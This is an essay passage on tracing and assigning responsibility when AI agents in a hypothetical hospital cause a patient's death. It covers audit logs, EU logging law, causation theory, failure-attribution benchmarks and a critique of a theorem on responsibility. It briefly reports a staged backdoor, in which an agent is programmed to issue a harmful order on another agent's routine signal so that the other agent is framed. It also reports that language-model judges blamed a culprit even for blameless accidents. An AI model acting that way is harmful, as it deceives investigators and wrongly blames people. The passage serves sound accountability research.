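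Even a protected entry can be false. If a nurse attaches a monitor to the wrong patient, the scheduler will sign someone else's healthy readings, and the signature will remain valid. A chain also cannot show that it includes everything relevant. A director might have phoned the manager and demanded an empty bed, or two agents might have influenced each other through a shared file that nobody logged. Hospitals can reduce the risk of omissions by sending every instruction through a checkpoint that logs it before passing it on, and by comparing the log with independent records such as the ward's admissions, but neither measure would reveal the phone call.

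### Authenticated calls that lead to nobody

Even if every agent in the hospital signed everything it did, the family might still not learn which human task led to the transfer. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the attribution gap in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. It occurs when a call (a request from one program to another) comes from a known agent with valid credentials, but nobody can connect it to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate.

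Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, roughly three quarters of deployments lack the accountability their security controls depend on. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would not be counted in the 28%.

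The gap appears because each agent can identify its caller but may not pass on the reason for the call, so the audit trail must record the links between delegations. According to *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), signatures can expose an impostor or an altered message, but reconstructing a whole task also requires a cryptographic link from each delegation to the one before. In one set of tests in *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), authenticated logs scored zero at identifying the agent behind an incident, while logs that also recorded who used each handoff and what resulted scored between 83% and 100%.

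If the hospital bought its agents from four vendors, the links would have to cross company boundaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that each organisation may log its own agents properly and still be unable to join its records to anyone else's. For example, the vendors might use different patient numbers, or clocks that differ by three minutes. The paper recommends a shared system of identities and signed log segments that investigators can combine. The hospital could arrange this much more easily in the purchase contracts than after a death.

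A complete chain to a human creates a different danger, because a careless reader could take it as proof of blame. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes attributing every action to the delegation under which an agent performed it, whether or not the delegator intended it. This is a sensible way to trace what happened, but it would put the duty manager's name at the top of every chain that night. Surapani and colleagues note that a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but no cryptography can prove that the person understood or intended what followed.

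### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Each action has a chain running from whatever carried it out back to the person who started the task. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record preserves these chains. Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links they can recover, counting the actor as the first and stopping at the first gap.

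Suppose the duty manager asks the planning agent to free a bed. The planning agent passes a proposal to the checking agent, which passes it to the scheduler. The scheduler then uses a dispatch tool to instruct the porters. The table compares a complete record with two records each missing one link.

| Who acted | Complete record | Scheduler did not log who passed it the task | Planning agent did not log who asked |
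|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Checking agent | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Scheduler | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dispatch tool | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Attribution Completeness | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Attribution Chain Depth | 14/4 = 3.5 | 8/4 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

The last column is an example of the attribution gap. Investigators can follow the porters' instruction back through four pieces of software, and the average depth is better than in the column beside it, but no action can be traced to a person. A hospital that reported only the depth would seem to have improved its records. Completeness counts every action equally, so a record could score 0.99 and be missing only the chain for the transfer that killed someone. Both measures suit tasks that pass from one agent to the next. When several agents jointly cause an outcome, investigators need a network of influences instead of a chain, and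 must work out how much each influence mattered.

*Auditable Agents* does not apply either measure to a real system. Its evidence comes from three separate studies, all using tools its authors developed. In the first, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues treat these as indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit, since a system that accepts unchecked inputs is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

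The second study tested a checkpoint that examines each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. The checkpoint added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model takes to respond. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But it reliably recorded only the immediate actor, not the full chain behind that actor, so it would not have closed the attribution gap.

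The third study used statistical patterns hidden in the agents' text, rather than logs, to work out which agent had written what. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. The method works only if someone adds the patterns in advance, and it identifies which agent wrote a passage but not who asked for it.

Nian and colleagues conclude that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable. This follows from their definition of accountability, which requires an auditor to determine whether the system broke a rule and which component was responsible. The conclusion does not hold for accountability in Bovens's sense. Air Canada had to answer to a tribunal and pay a customer even though nobody reconstructed how its chatbot had produced the wrong answer.

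### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log contents, which includes the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name whoever authorised an action or to resist tampering.

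Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires companies that provide the systems to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use them. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the three years that the new product liability directive normally gives victims to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deleted an intensive-care system's logs after seven months would meet the six-month minimum but might still have to argue that the period suited the system's purpose.

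These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The hospital's agents might fall into either group or neither, depending on how the vendors describe their purpose. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law is protective enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, which could include logging.

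Vendors have little official guidance on what a good log looks like. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, a standard on quality management. Organisations may also comply only on paper. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most medium-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that those policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

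### When keeping records changes the work

The anthropologist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials often simplify things to measure them, then reshape the world to fit the measurements. German foresters in the eighteenth century, for example, counted timber and ignored everything else in the forest. They then planted rows of a single species, which were easy to count. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil and trees healthy.

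Michael Power made a similar argument about organisations in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot watch everyone work, so they check an organisation's control systems, and the organisation learns to produce systems that are easy to check. In the hospital, a rule that managers must spend two minutes on each transfer would soon fill the log with two-minute approvals, some from managers who had read the notes and others from managers who had only left the screen open.

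*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the same problem in automated decisions. An organisation can keep producing proof that it followed a procedure while losing the evidence needed to judge whether the procedure was any good. The log may contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the system was suitable for making it. The log alone also can't show whether a human reviewer exercised real judgement or reviewed the decision only as a formality.

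These are reasons not to rely on the log alone. Planting fictitious patients works partly because the manager cannot pass the test by tidying the paperwork. An inspector could also pick a few transfers at random and ask the ward nurses what happened.

### Horizon

False records can seriously harm the people they are used against. The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, in cases involving Horizon figures. Some went to prison, and many were ruined. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters had little access to the data they needed to show this.

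In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions remotely, in some cases making them look like the sub-postmaster's own. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

Better signatures could have helped with the second problem, provided that Fujitsu's staff did not have the sub-postmasters' keys, but they would not have fixed the bugs. A hash chain would have preserved every false shortfall and might have made the figures even more persuasive to a jury. A court that receives the scheduler's log should therefore also ask for evidence about the logging software, including its known faults, and let the person the log incriminates test it. The duty manager needs this protection most, because the log probably contains the manager's name and came from companies that would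 prefer the manager to be at fault.

### Who holds the data

Tamper-proof logs are no use to people who cannot get them. In April 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car had sent Tesla a file of crash data, which Tesla later said it could not find. An expert for the victims' side then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla denied having hidden it deliberately.

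In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla had said it would appeal. The victims' side could prove that the uploaded file existed only because the car had survived with traces of the upload inside it. If the system were a scheduler running on a vendor's servers, the family's expert would have no wreckage to examine. If the vendor had to submit a hash of each night's log to a regulator, it could not plausibly deny later that the log had existed. The family would still need a court order to read the log, and the hash could not restore it if the vendor had destroyed it.

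Kroll warns that good records do not produce accountability on their own, because the authorities may fail to act on them. For example, the hospital's regulator could receive a root hash every hour for ten years and never look at a transfer.

### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to explain the death would contain the medical details of everyone the scheduler considered that night, including patients it never moved. Surapani and colleagues point out such logs are attractive targets for thieves. The log would also show how many seconds each manager spent on each patient, and staff might reasonably object to this degree of surveillance. Under European data protection law, organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues admit they have not shown which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit.

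The hospital could partly solve this by keeping the medical notes in a separate, restricted store and putting only their hashes in the chain. It could then delete the notes later without breaking the chain. It would need to add random data to each note before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as a blood pressure reading, and check the guess against the hash. But once the notes are deleted, investigators can prove only that the scheduler used some document, not what it contained. The hospital still has to decide how long a family may need the notes.

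Most of the cost of an audit trail is paying people to keep the vendors' formats compatible, test whether anyone can retrieve an old entry, and read the results. Storing the entries is cheap by comparison. If the regional service handles 500 transfers an hour and each produces 200 entries of 10 kilobytes, that comes to 2.4 million entries and 24 gigabytes a day.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of risky actions and summaries of the rest. This saves money but requires someone to predict which actions will matter. The patient's transfer is an obvious candidate for a full record, but the change to rule set 214 at 19:05, seven hours before the transfer, might have looked like routine maintenance. Rule changes are rare compared with transfers, so a hospital that can afford full records of only some actions should include every rule change.

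## Dividing responsibility among many agents

Suppose the hospital kept a complete audit trail, with every message the four agents exchanged, the rules in force that night and the screen the duty manager saw, and nobody disputes any of it. Investigators still have to work out which agents caused the transfer and how much each contributed.

This is fairly easy if the porters received one order, so suppose they received two orders to move the patient, one from the planning agent and one from the scheduler. Either would have been enough. The patient did not meet the hospital's safety criteria, so the checking agent had a duty to send a halt, which would have cancelled both orders, but it sent nothing. Assume also that the patient would have survived in intensive care.

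### Testing for a cause

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If the scheduler had given no order, the porters would have followed the planning agent's, and vice versa. By this test, neither order seems to have caused the transfer, an absurd result known as the problem of redundancy.

The test also fails when one act causes an outcome before another act can, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the scheduler's order arrives at 02:14, the porters move the patient at 02:30, and the planning agent's order arrives at 02:35, when the bed is already empty. The scheduler's order caused the move, but without it the porters would have moved the patient a few minutes later on the planning agent's order.

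Too many omissions pass the but-for test. The patient would have stayed in intensive care if the checking agent had sent a halt, but also if the hospital director, the ward sister or one of the vendor's engineers had stopped the transfer. We single out the checking agent because its job was to stop unsafe transfers, but the test doesn't take anyone's job into account.

A legal test called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) handles redundancy better. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The scheduler's order and the missing halt were together sufficient to move the patient. The missing halt alone was not, so the scheduler's order was a cause. The planning agent's order was also a cause, because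 it formed another sufficient set with the missing halt. The order that arrived at 02:35 was not a cause, because it could have moved the patient only if the patient was still in the bed, and by then the patient was not.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made this kind of reasoning precise enough for a computer to carry out. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews their definition and compares it with Wright's. Investigators begin with a model, which lists the things that could have gone differently and has an equation for what each one depends on. In the hospital, the main equation is that the patient moves if at least one order arrives in time and no halt does. In a version of the definition that Halpern published in 2015, an event or group of events is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

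1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Investigators can hold some other facts as they actually were (or none), so that the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different.
3. No smaller group of events meets condition 2.

Condition 2 deals with preemption. Investigators hold fixed the fact that the porters never acted on the 02:35 order, then ask what would have happened without the 02:14 order. The patient would have stayed, so the 02:14 order is a cause. When both orders arrive in time, neither is a cause alone, but each is part of the joint cause they form together.

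The result depends on the causal model as well as the record. Suppose the scheduler sent its order only because it had received a copy of the planning agent's order. Without the planning agent's order, neither order would have been sent, so the planning agent's order would pass even the but-for test. A log that listed only the two orders and their times would not show whether one depended on the other.

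Investigators also have to choose what to put in the model. If it includes the ward sister's failure to intervene, that failure is a cause too. Halpern describes a refinement that considers how normal each event was, since people tend to pick out abnormal events as causes. This helps explain why the checking agent's silence stands out more than the work of the porters, who move beds every night. But somebody has to decide what counts as normal, and in a hospital that depends partly on what people and programs are supposed to do.

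### How much each agent mattered

Under these definitions, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1, which measures how close an event was to being decisive. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event would decide the outcome by itself. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any given vote was decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

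In the hospital, the scheduler's order would have been decisive if the planning agent had not sent one. That requires one other change, so the scheduler gets a responsibility of 1/2, and the planning agent gets 1/2 for the same reason. The checking agent gets 1, because a halt would have kept the patient in intensive care with no other changes.

These degrees add up to 2. They can exceed 1 in total because each measures how close one event was to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total. If a third agent had also ordered the transfer, each order would get 1/3 and the checking agent would still get 1. If one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third, and the harm depends on all three, each gets 1. Splitting a bill for damages requires a further rule, because those shares must add up to 1.

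Someone can have a high degree of responsibility without having behaved badly. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew. Suppose the duty manager believed there was a 1 in 50 chance that approving a batch unread would be decisive for a death, and otherwise would make no difference. The manager's degree of blame would be 1/50, even if the approval turned out to be decisive. Someone still has to decide whether to use the odds the manager believed or the odds a careful manager would have worked out, because the formula does not specify what a person should have known.

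### How well software finds the culprit

A person can work through a system with three relevant events by hand, but for longer logs, researchers are trying to get language models to find the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures by 127 systems of agents. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures. For each one, they identified the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these cases by discussion.

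In 2025, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was correct 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was correct only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when it read the log one step at a time.

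Scores have risen a lot since then. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model turn each log into a diagram of which steps influenced which, then search the diagram for the error. This method found the right step in 55.2% of the shorter, automatically generated cases and the right agent in 71.2%. The same model, Opus 5, found the right step in 46.4% of these cases from the raw log alone, so much of the progress since 2025 has probably come from better models. The right step is still harder to find in the longer logs, where Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right agent in 74.1% of cases but the right step in only 32.8%. On both kinds of log together, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)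 reports 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step.

Two methods from November 2026 improve on some competing methods. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces errors backwards from users' complaints, or from the failure itself when nobody complained. It was 37% more accurate at finding the root cause than the strongest competing method tested on shorter logs, and 14% more accurate on longer ones. These gains are relative, so a 37% gain would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 41%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) slightly outperformed the most accurate methods it was compared with while processing 66% to 90% less text.

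Some failures may have no single correct attribution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. These can be different steps, so two investigators could name different errors and both be right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating attribution as a rigid labelling task, and introduces one that allows for several experts' views of the same failure.

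Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by agents handling simulated airline and retail customers, looking for an action that had made success impossible. Only 66 of the failures contained one. In most of the others, the agent just stopped before finishing the job, and the failure was attributed by convention to the point where it stopped. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Several published methods still clearly beat this kind of rule on other benchmarks, but a method's high score means little until someone has compared it with such a rule.

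Results also vary greatly between benchmarks. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 12% of the longer Who&When logs, 72% of cases in its successor, Who&When Pro, and 32% of cases in TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). An engineer could reasonably use a tool like this to decide where to look first, but a court could not rely on it to decide which vendor's agent caused a death.

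### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen argue that naming a single culprit is the wrong goal. By their count, in 58.7% of the Who&When failures, a verifier or coordinator stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labelled the culprit. The checking agent would go unnoticed in the same way. Their tool, Audita, can instead assign a degree of responsibility to each agent, person or machine involved.

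Someone first has to define the harm, for example "a patient who fails the safety criteria leaves intensive care". Each signed message in the record lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect its author intended. Investigators can therefore see whether the scheduler was acting on the planning agent's order or independently. Audita then takes three steps:

1. The gate removes any message whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the harm. An order that reached the porters after the patient had left would drop out here.
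2. The grading step applies Halpern's 2015 definition to whatever remains and calculates degrees of responsibility. It treats a required message that nobody sent as an event in its own right, so the missing halt can receive a degree like any order.
3. The replay step runs the incident again without each proposed cause. Audita reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount.

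The last step means that Audita should miss a cause more often than it blames an innocent agent. But an agent can cause harm without being at fault, so the verdict has four parts taken from negligence law: duty (what the agent had to do), breach (whether it failed to do it), causation (its degree of responsibility), and harm (what happened and how serious it was). Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

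The hospital might have registered these duties before the death:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Causation | Culpable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Propose only patients who meet the criteria | Yes | 1/2 | Yes |
| Scheduler | Order only transfers the manager approved | No | 1/2 | No |
| Checking agent | Halt any transfer that fails the criteria | Yes | 1 | Yes |

The scheduler and the planning agent mattered equally to the outcome, but the scheduler broke no rule because the manager had approved the transfer. If the planning agent's order had arrived too late to matter, Audita would report that the agent broke its duty but did not cause the move.

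Keeping fault separate from causation also protects agents from being framed. Suppose someone programs the scheduler to send a dangerous order whenever the forecasting agent issues its routine forecast, and otherwise to behave normally. The forecast is then a cause of the harm, with a degree of 1, although the forecasting agent did nothing unusual. Du and Chen staged 600 similar attacks, using agents with valid signing keys. Every attack made an innocent agent a cause, but Audita never found that agent culpable and always identified the attacker.

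All this assumes exact reruns, no influence outside the recorded messages and no stolen signing keys. If investigators cannot rerun a component exactly, as with many commercial models, the replay gives only a statistical estimate. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility but attributed none to the wrong party.

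### What the tests measured

Du and Chen tested Audita on live language models solving school arithmetic problems. In each run, a planner organised the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and compared the degrees of responsibility that each method reported with the true ones. They call the total difference the responsibility error. Audita's was 0.159, even without access to the correct answers. A language model judge that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589.

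The judge was at a disadvantage because it could name only one culprit. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the solver made a mistake that the aggregator would have stopped by doing its duty. The judge was bound to get those cases partly wrong. The comparison also favored Audita because the true degrees of responsibility came from the same theory that Audita uses. A method based on Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors, came much closer to the true degrees than the judge did, with an error of 0.223. On the smallest model tested, its error was 0.041, lower than Audita's 0.111.

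Audita had no advantage on the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun. A reduced version that only read the logs identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model. Audita's advantage comes from replaying the incident, so a hospital that cannot do this should not expect much from it.

The physical tests used robots in a simulated facility. Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 incidents, and based its structures mainly on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's perfect score on these incidents is good evidence that the software calculates what it should, but it cannot show whether a court would accept the theory. The accident records did not include the case of two sufficient commands, which Du and Chen took from legal and philosophical writing.

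The most worrying result for language-model judges comes from 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. The judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer, whereas Audita never blamed anyone. If a hospital gave such a judge the log of an unavoidable death, the judge would probably blame someone, and the duty manager would be an obvious choice.

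The judges did badly with omissions too. In 74 further incidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the halt command required before anyone enters the area. Every command that was sent followed the rules. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers listed the party that had failed to send the halt as a candidate. An investigator who used a judge on the hospital's log would therefore already have to suspect the checking agent in order to list it as a candidate.

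Audita may also help prevent repeat incidents. Fixes based on its verdicts averted 2.4 times as much simulated harm as random fixes of the same size. But the time it takes to analyse an incident roughly doubles with each additional event that might have contributed, from about one second for eight events to about a minute for 14. If that continued, 30 events would take around 47 days. A night's work by four hospital agents could easily include more than 30 such events, so investigators would have to narrow the list themselves.

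### Mistakes that break no rule

Du and Chen also prove a limit that applies to any auditor, human or software, who has only the record and a list of duties. They call it the completeness barrier. Suppose the scheduler follows every rule and uses accurate information, but still picks the wrong patient to move, and someone dies as a result. An auditor who counts this as a breach condemns an agent that did everything required of it, while one who doesn't leaves a fatal mistake unmarked. As long as agents that follow the rules sometimes make harmful mistakes, no standard of breach can clear all of those agents and also catch every harmful mistake.

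The auditor could catch every harmful error only by knowing the right answer in each case. That is easy for an arithmetic problem, but in a crowded intensive care unit the auditor would have to know which patient should have kept the bed, the same problem the hospital bought the scheduler to solve.

Du and Chen accept the consequence and, like negligence law, treat honest mistakes as not culpable. An auditor can then certify only that an agent kept to its duties, not that its decision was right. The family may get an accurate account of how the patient died without anyone being found at fault.

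### Duties that people have to set beforehand

A complete record establishes what happened. Identifying causes also requires a model of what could have gone differently, and assigning fault requires a standard of duty for the agents. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

In the hospital example, changing one line about an agent's duty would be enough to change whether it is culpable. If the scheduler had been required to recheck the patient's latest observations before sending any order, and had not done so, it would have been culpable for breaching that duty, even though every message and every degree of responsibility stayed the same. If the checking agent had been required only to flag unsafe transfers on the manager's screen, and had done so, it would have been cleared. Its failure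 to halt the transfer might not even have appeared in the model, because Audita includes an omission only where someone had a duty to act.

It matters when people set these duties, because after a death each vendor has an interest in a standard that its own agent met, and the hospital has an interest in one that the vendors' agents failed. The hospital and its vendors could agree on the duties in their purchase contracts, before anyone knows whom they will benefit, but companies negotiating only with one another might choose duties that are easy to meet. A regulator could require stricter ones. Du and Chen say that every verdict should state the standard behind it, which would at least let the family see whether the duties were too weak.

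People also decide what the duties are. If the hospital never assigned a duty to stop unsafe transfers, investigators can learn that from the contracts without replaying any messages.

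## Whether responsibility can always be fully assigned

Clear duties and complete records help only if responsibility can be divided fairly. In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga argue that for some groups of people and machines, it can't be. If they are right, the hospital could have a perfect audit trail and still be unable to assign all the responsibility for the patient's death.

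### Four requirements and a threshold

The theorem is about dividing responsibility for a type of outcome among the people and machines in a system. Let r be one participant's share. Let f be that participant's foresight, meaning the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew at the time. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four requirements for a legitimate division:

1. Causal contribution: r > 0 only if the participant's action affected the probability of the outcome.
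2. Foresight cap: r ≤ f for every participant.
3. Non-trivial share: r ≥ t for at least one participant, where t is some minimum above zero.
4. Full allocation: the shares of all participants add up to 1.

These requirements supposedly conflict when people and machines form a feedback loop. Suppose that whenever the duty manager rejects a proposal, the planning agent revises its proposals, the scheduler reorders the list, and the manager reviews the result. Each of the three then reacts to the other two.

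How well anyone in the loop can foresee the result depends on each machine's "compound autonomy", which is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how much of what the machine believes its supervisor cannot infer from their own beliefs. A machine that scores about 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of about 0.8. Let A be the lowest compound autonomy among the machines in the loop, and n the number of participants, human and machine. The proof then takes four steps:

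1. Nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome without predicting a machine, so each participant's foresight is at most 1 − A.
2. Some outcomes depend only on the loop, so only its n participants can have a share of the responsibility for them.
3. By the foresight cap, their shares add up to at most n(1 − A).
4. The shares must add up to 1, so n(1 − A) must be at least 1. This is impossible if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

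The threshold, 1 − 1/n, is called the "accountability horizon". In a system with several loops, n is the size of the smallest loop that includes both people and machines. The table shows what happens when A is 0.8.

| Participants in the loop | Threshold | Largest possible share | Largest possible total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
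| 5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the hospital's loop of three, 40% of the responsibility would belong to nobody. Adding seven more agents would leave none unassigned, so on this model longer loops are easier to govern. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands. It happens because the model gives every participant the same foresight cap, no matter how many others they have to predict.

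Tibebu and Shemtaga analyze three invented systems, all of which start out governable. A clinical system of doctors and AI agents has a compound autonomy of 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.67. A trading system is closer to the threshold, at 0.621, and crosses it only when they raise its agents' autonomy to 0.7. At that level, 10% of the responsibility is left unassigned. In the third system, officials review everything the AI produces and the AI does not adapt to their responses, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

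### A gamble with no machine in it

Suppose someone drops a brick from a roof, knowing it has a 30% chance of hitting a passer-by, and it hits one. Their foresight is 0.3, so their share of the responsibility can be at most 0.3. But nobody else was involved, so their share must be 1. The limit leaves 70% of the responsibility with nobody, and it would leave 1% even if the risk had been 99%. The requirements therefore conflict even without an AI or a loop.

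The example contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that systems without feedback loops are always governable. It also suggests that the foresight cap measures the wrong thing. The person on the roof understood the risk perfectly, and 30% was the size of the risk, not how well they foresaw it. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the cap partly on a theory in tort law that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is about a past event, and once the brick has hit someone, the probability that the person who dropped it caused the injury is 100%.

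The cap could instead depend on how well someone could have known the risk. The person on the roof would then bear full responsibility, as they should. But a hospital board that knew the scheduler would cause roughly one death in 10,000 transfers would also have known the risk, even if nobody could predict which patient would die. The scheduler's unpredictability would no longer limit the board's share, so the theorem would not follow.

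### From information to probability

The proof also depends on the claim that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − A. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this from a limit on how much information each participant has about the outcome. But people can often predict a common outcome with no information about the other participants. If the hospital's loop moves at least one patient on 95% of nights, the duty manager can put tonight's chance at 95% without knowing anything about the agents' plans. The theorem would still cap the manager's foresight at 20%.

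One inequality in the paper's appendix allows for this. It limits a person's foresight to the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus a term for the information they have. The final bound omits the base rate without explanation. The longer proof for loops limits how accurately each participant can predict a machine's action, but it has a similar flaw, because someone who knows nothing about a machine can still guess a yes-or-no choice correctly half the time.

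The bound cannot be right in general, so the proof of the theorem fails as it stands. Suppose the patient can only move or stay. The manager's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 1. Anyone outside the loop who cannot affect one outcome cannot affect the other either, so the bound should apply to both. But if A is 0.8, the bound limits each probability to 0.2, and they add up to at most 0.4 instead of 1.

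The claim that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome is also doubtful. The appendix's argument is that an outsider cannot change the equations that describe how the loop's members behave, but an outsider can still change the numbers that go into them. For example, the forecasting agent is outside the hospital's loop, yet a different forecast could lead the planning agent to propose different transfers.

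Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. They would give each participant a share in proportion to their foresight. If three participants have foresight of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their shares are 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27, all within their caps. But this works only if the foresight figures add up to at least 1. If each of the three had only a 1% chance of foreseeing a rare harm, each would still get a share of a third, far above the cap of 0.01. They argue that the total must reach 1 because the NESS test divides causal responsibility completely, but the test only establishes whether something was a cause and does not assign shares.

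The threshold therefore does not separate systems that people can govern from systems they cannot. It matched the results of 3,000 simulated systems exactly, but the simulations used the theorem's own formula to calculate the unassigned share of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these experiments test only the model's internal consistency.

### Responsibility is not a pie

Courts regularly depart from two of the four requirements. They ignore the foresight cap when they apply strict liability, and under joint liability several defendants can each owe the full amount. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Richard Wright's work on causation to support full allocation. But Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguishes what caused a harm from who is legally responsible and who finally has to pay.

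Wright was also one of the lawyers behind a brief to the US Supreme Court in a case about railway workers with asbestosis. In *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents*, Rothstein and other law professors (2002) argued that anyone who wrongfully contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. The victim's total compensation still cannot exceed the damage. The Court ruled for the workers in 2003. Full allocation fits other parts of American law better, since many states have restricted or abolished joint liability, according to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*. In those states, a court may make each defendant pay only for its own share.

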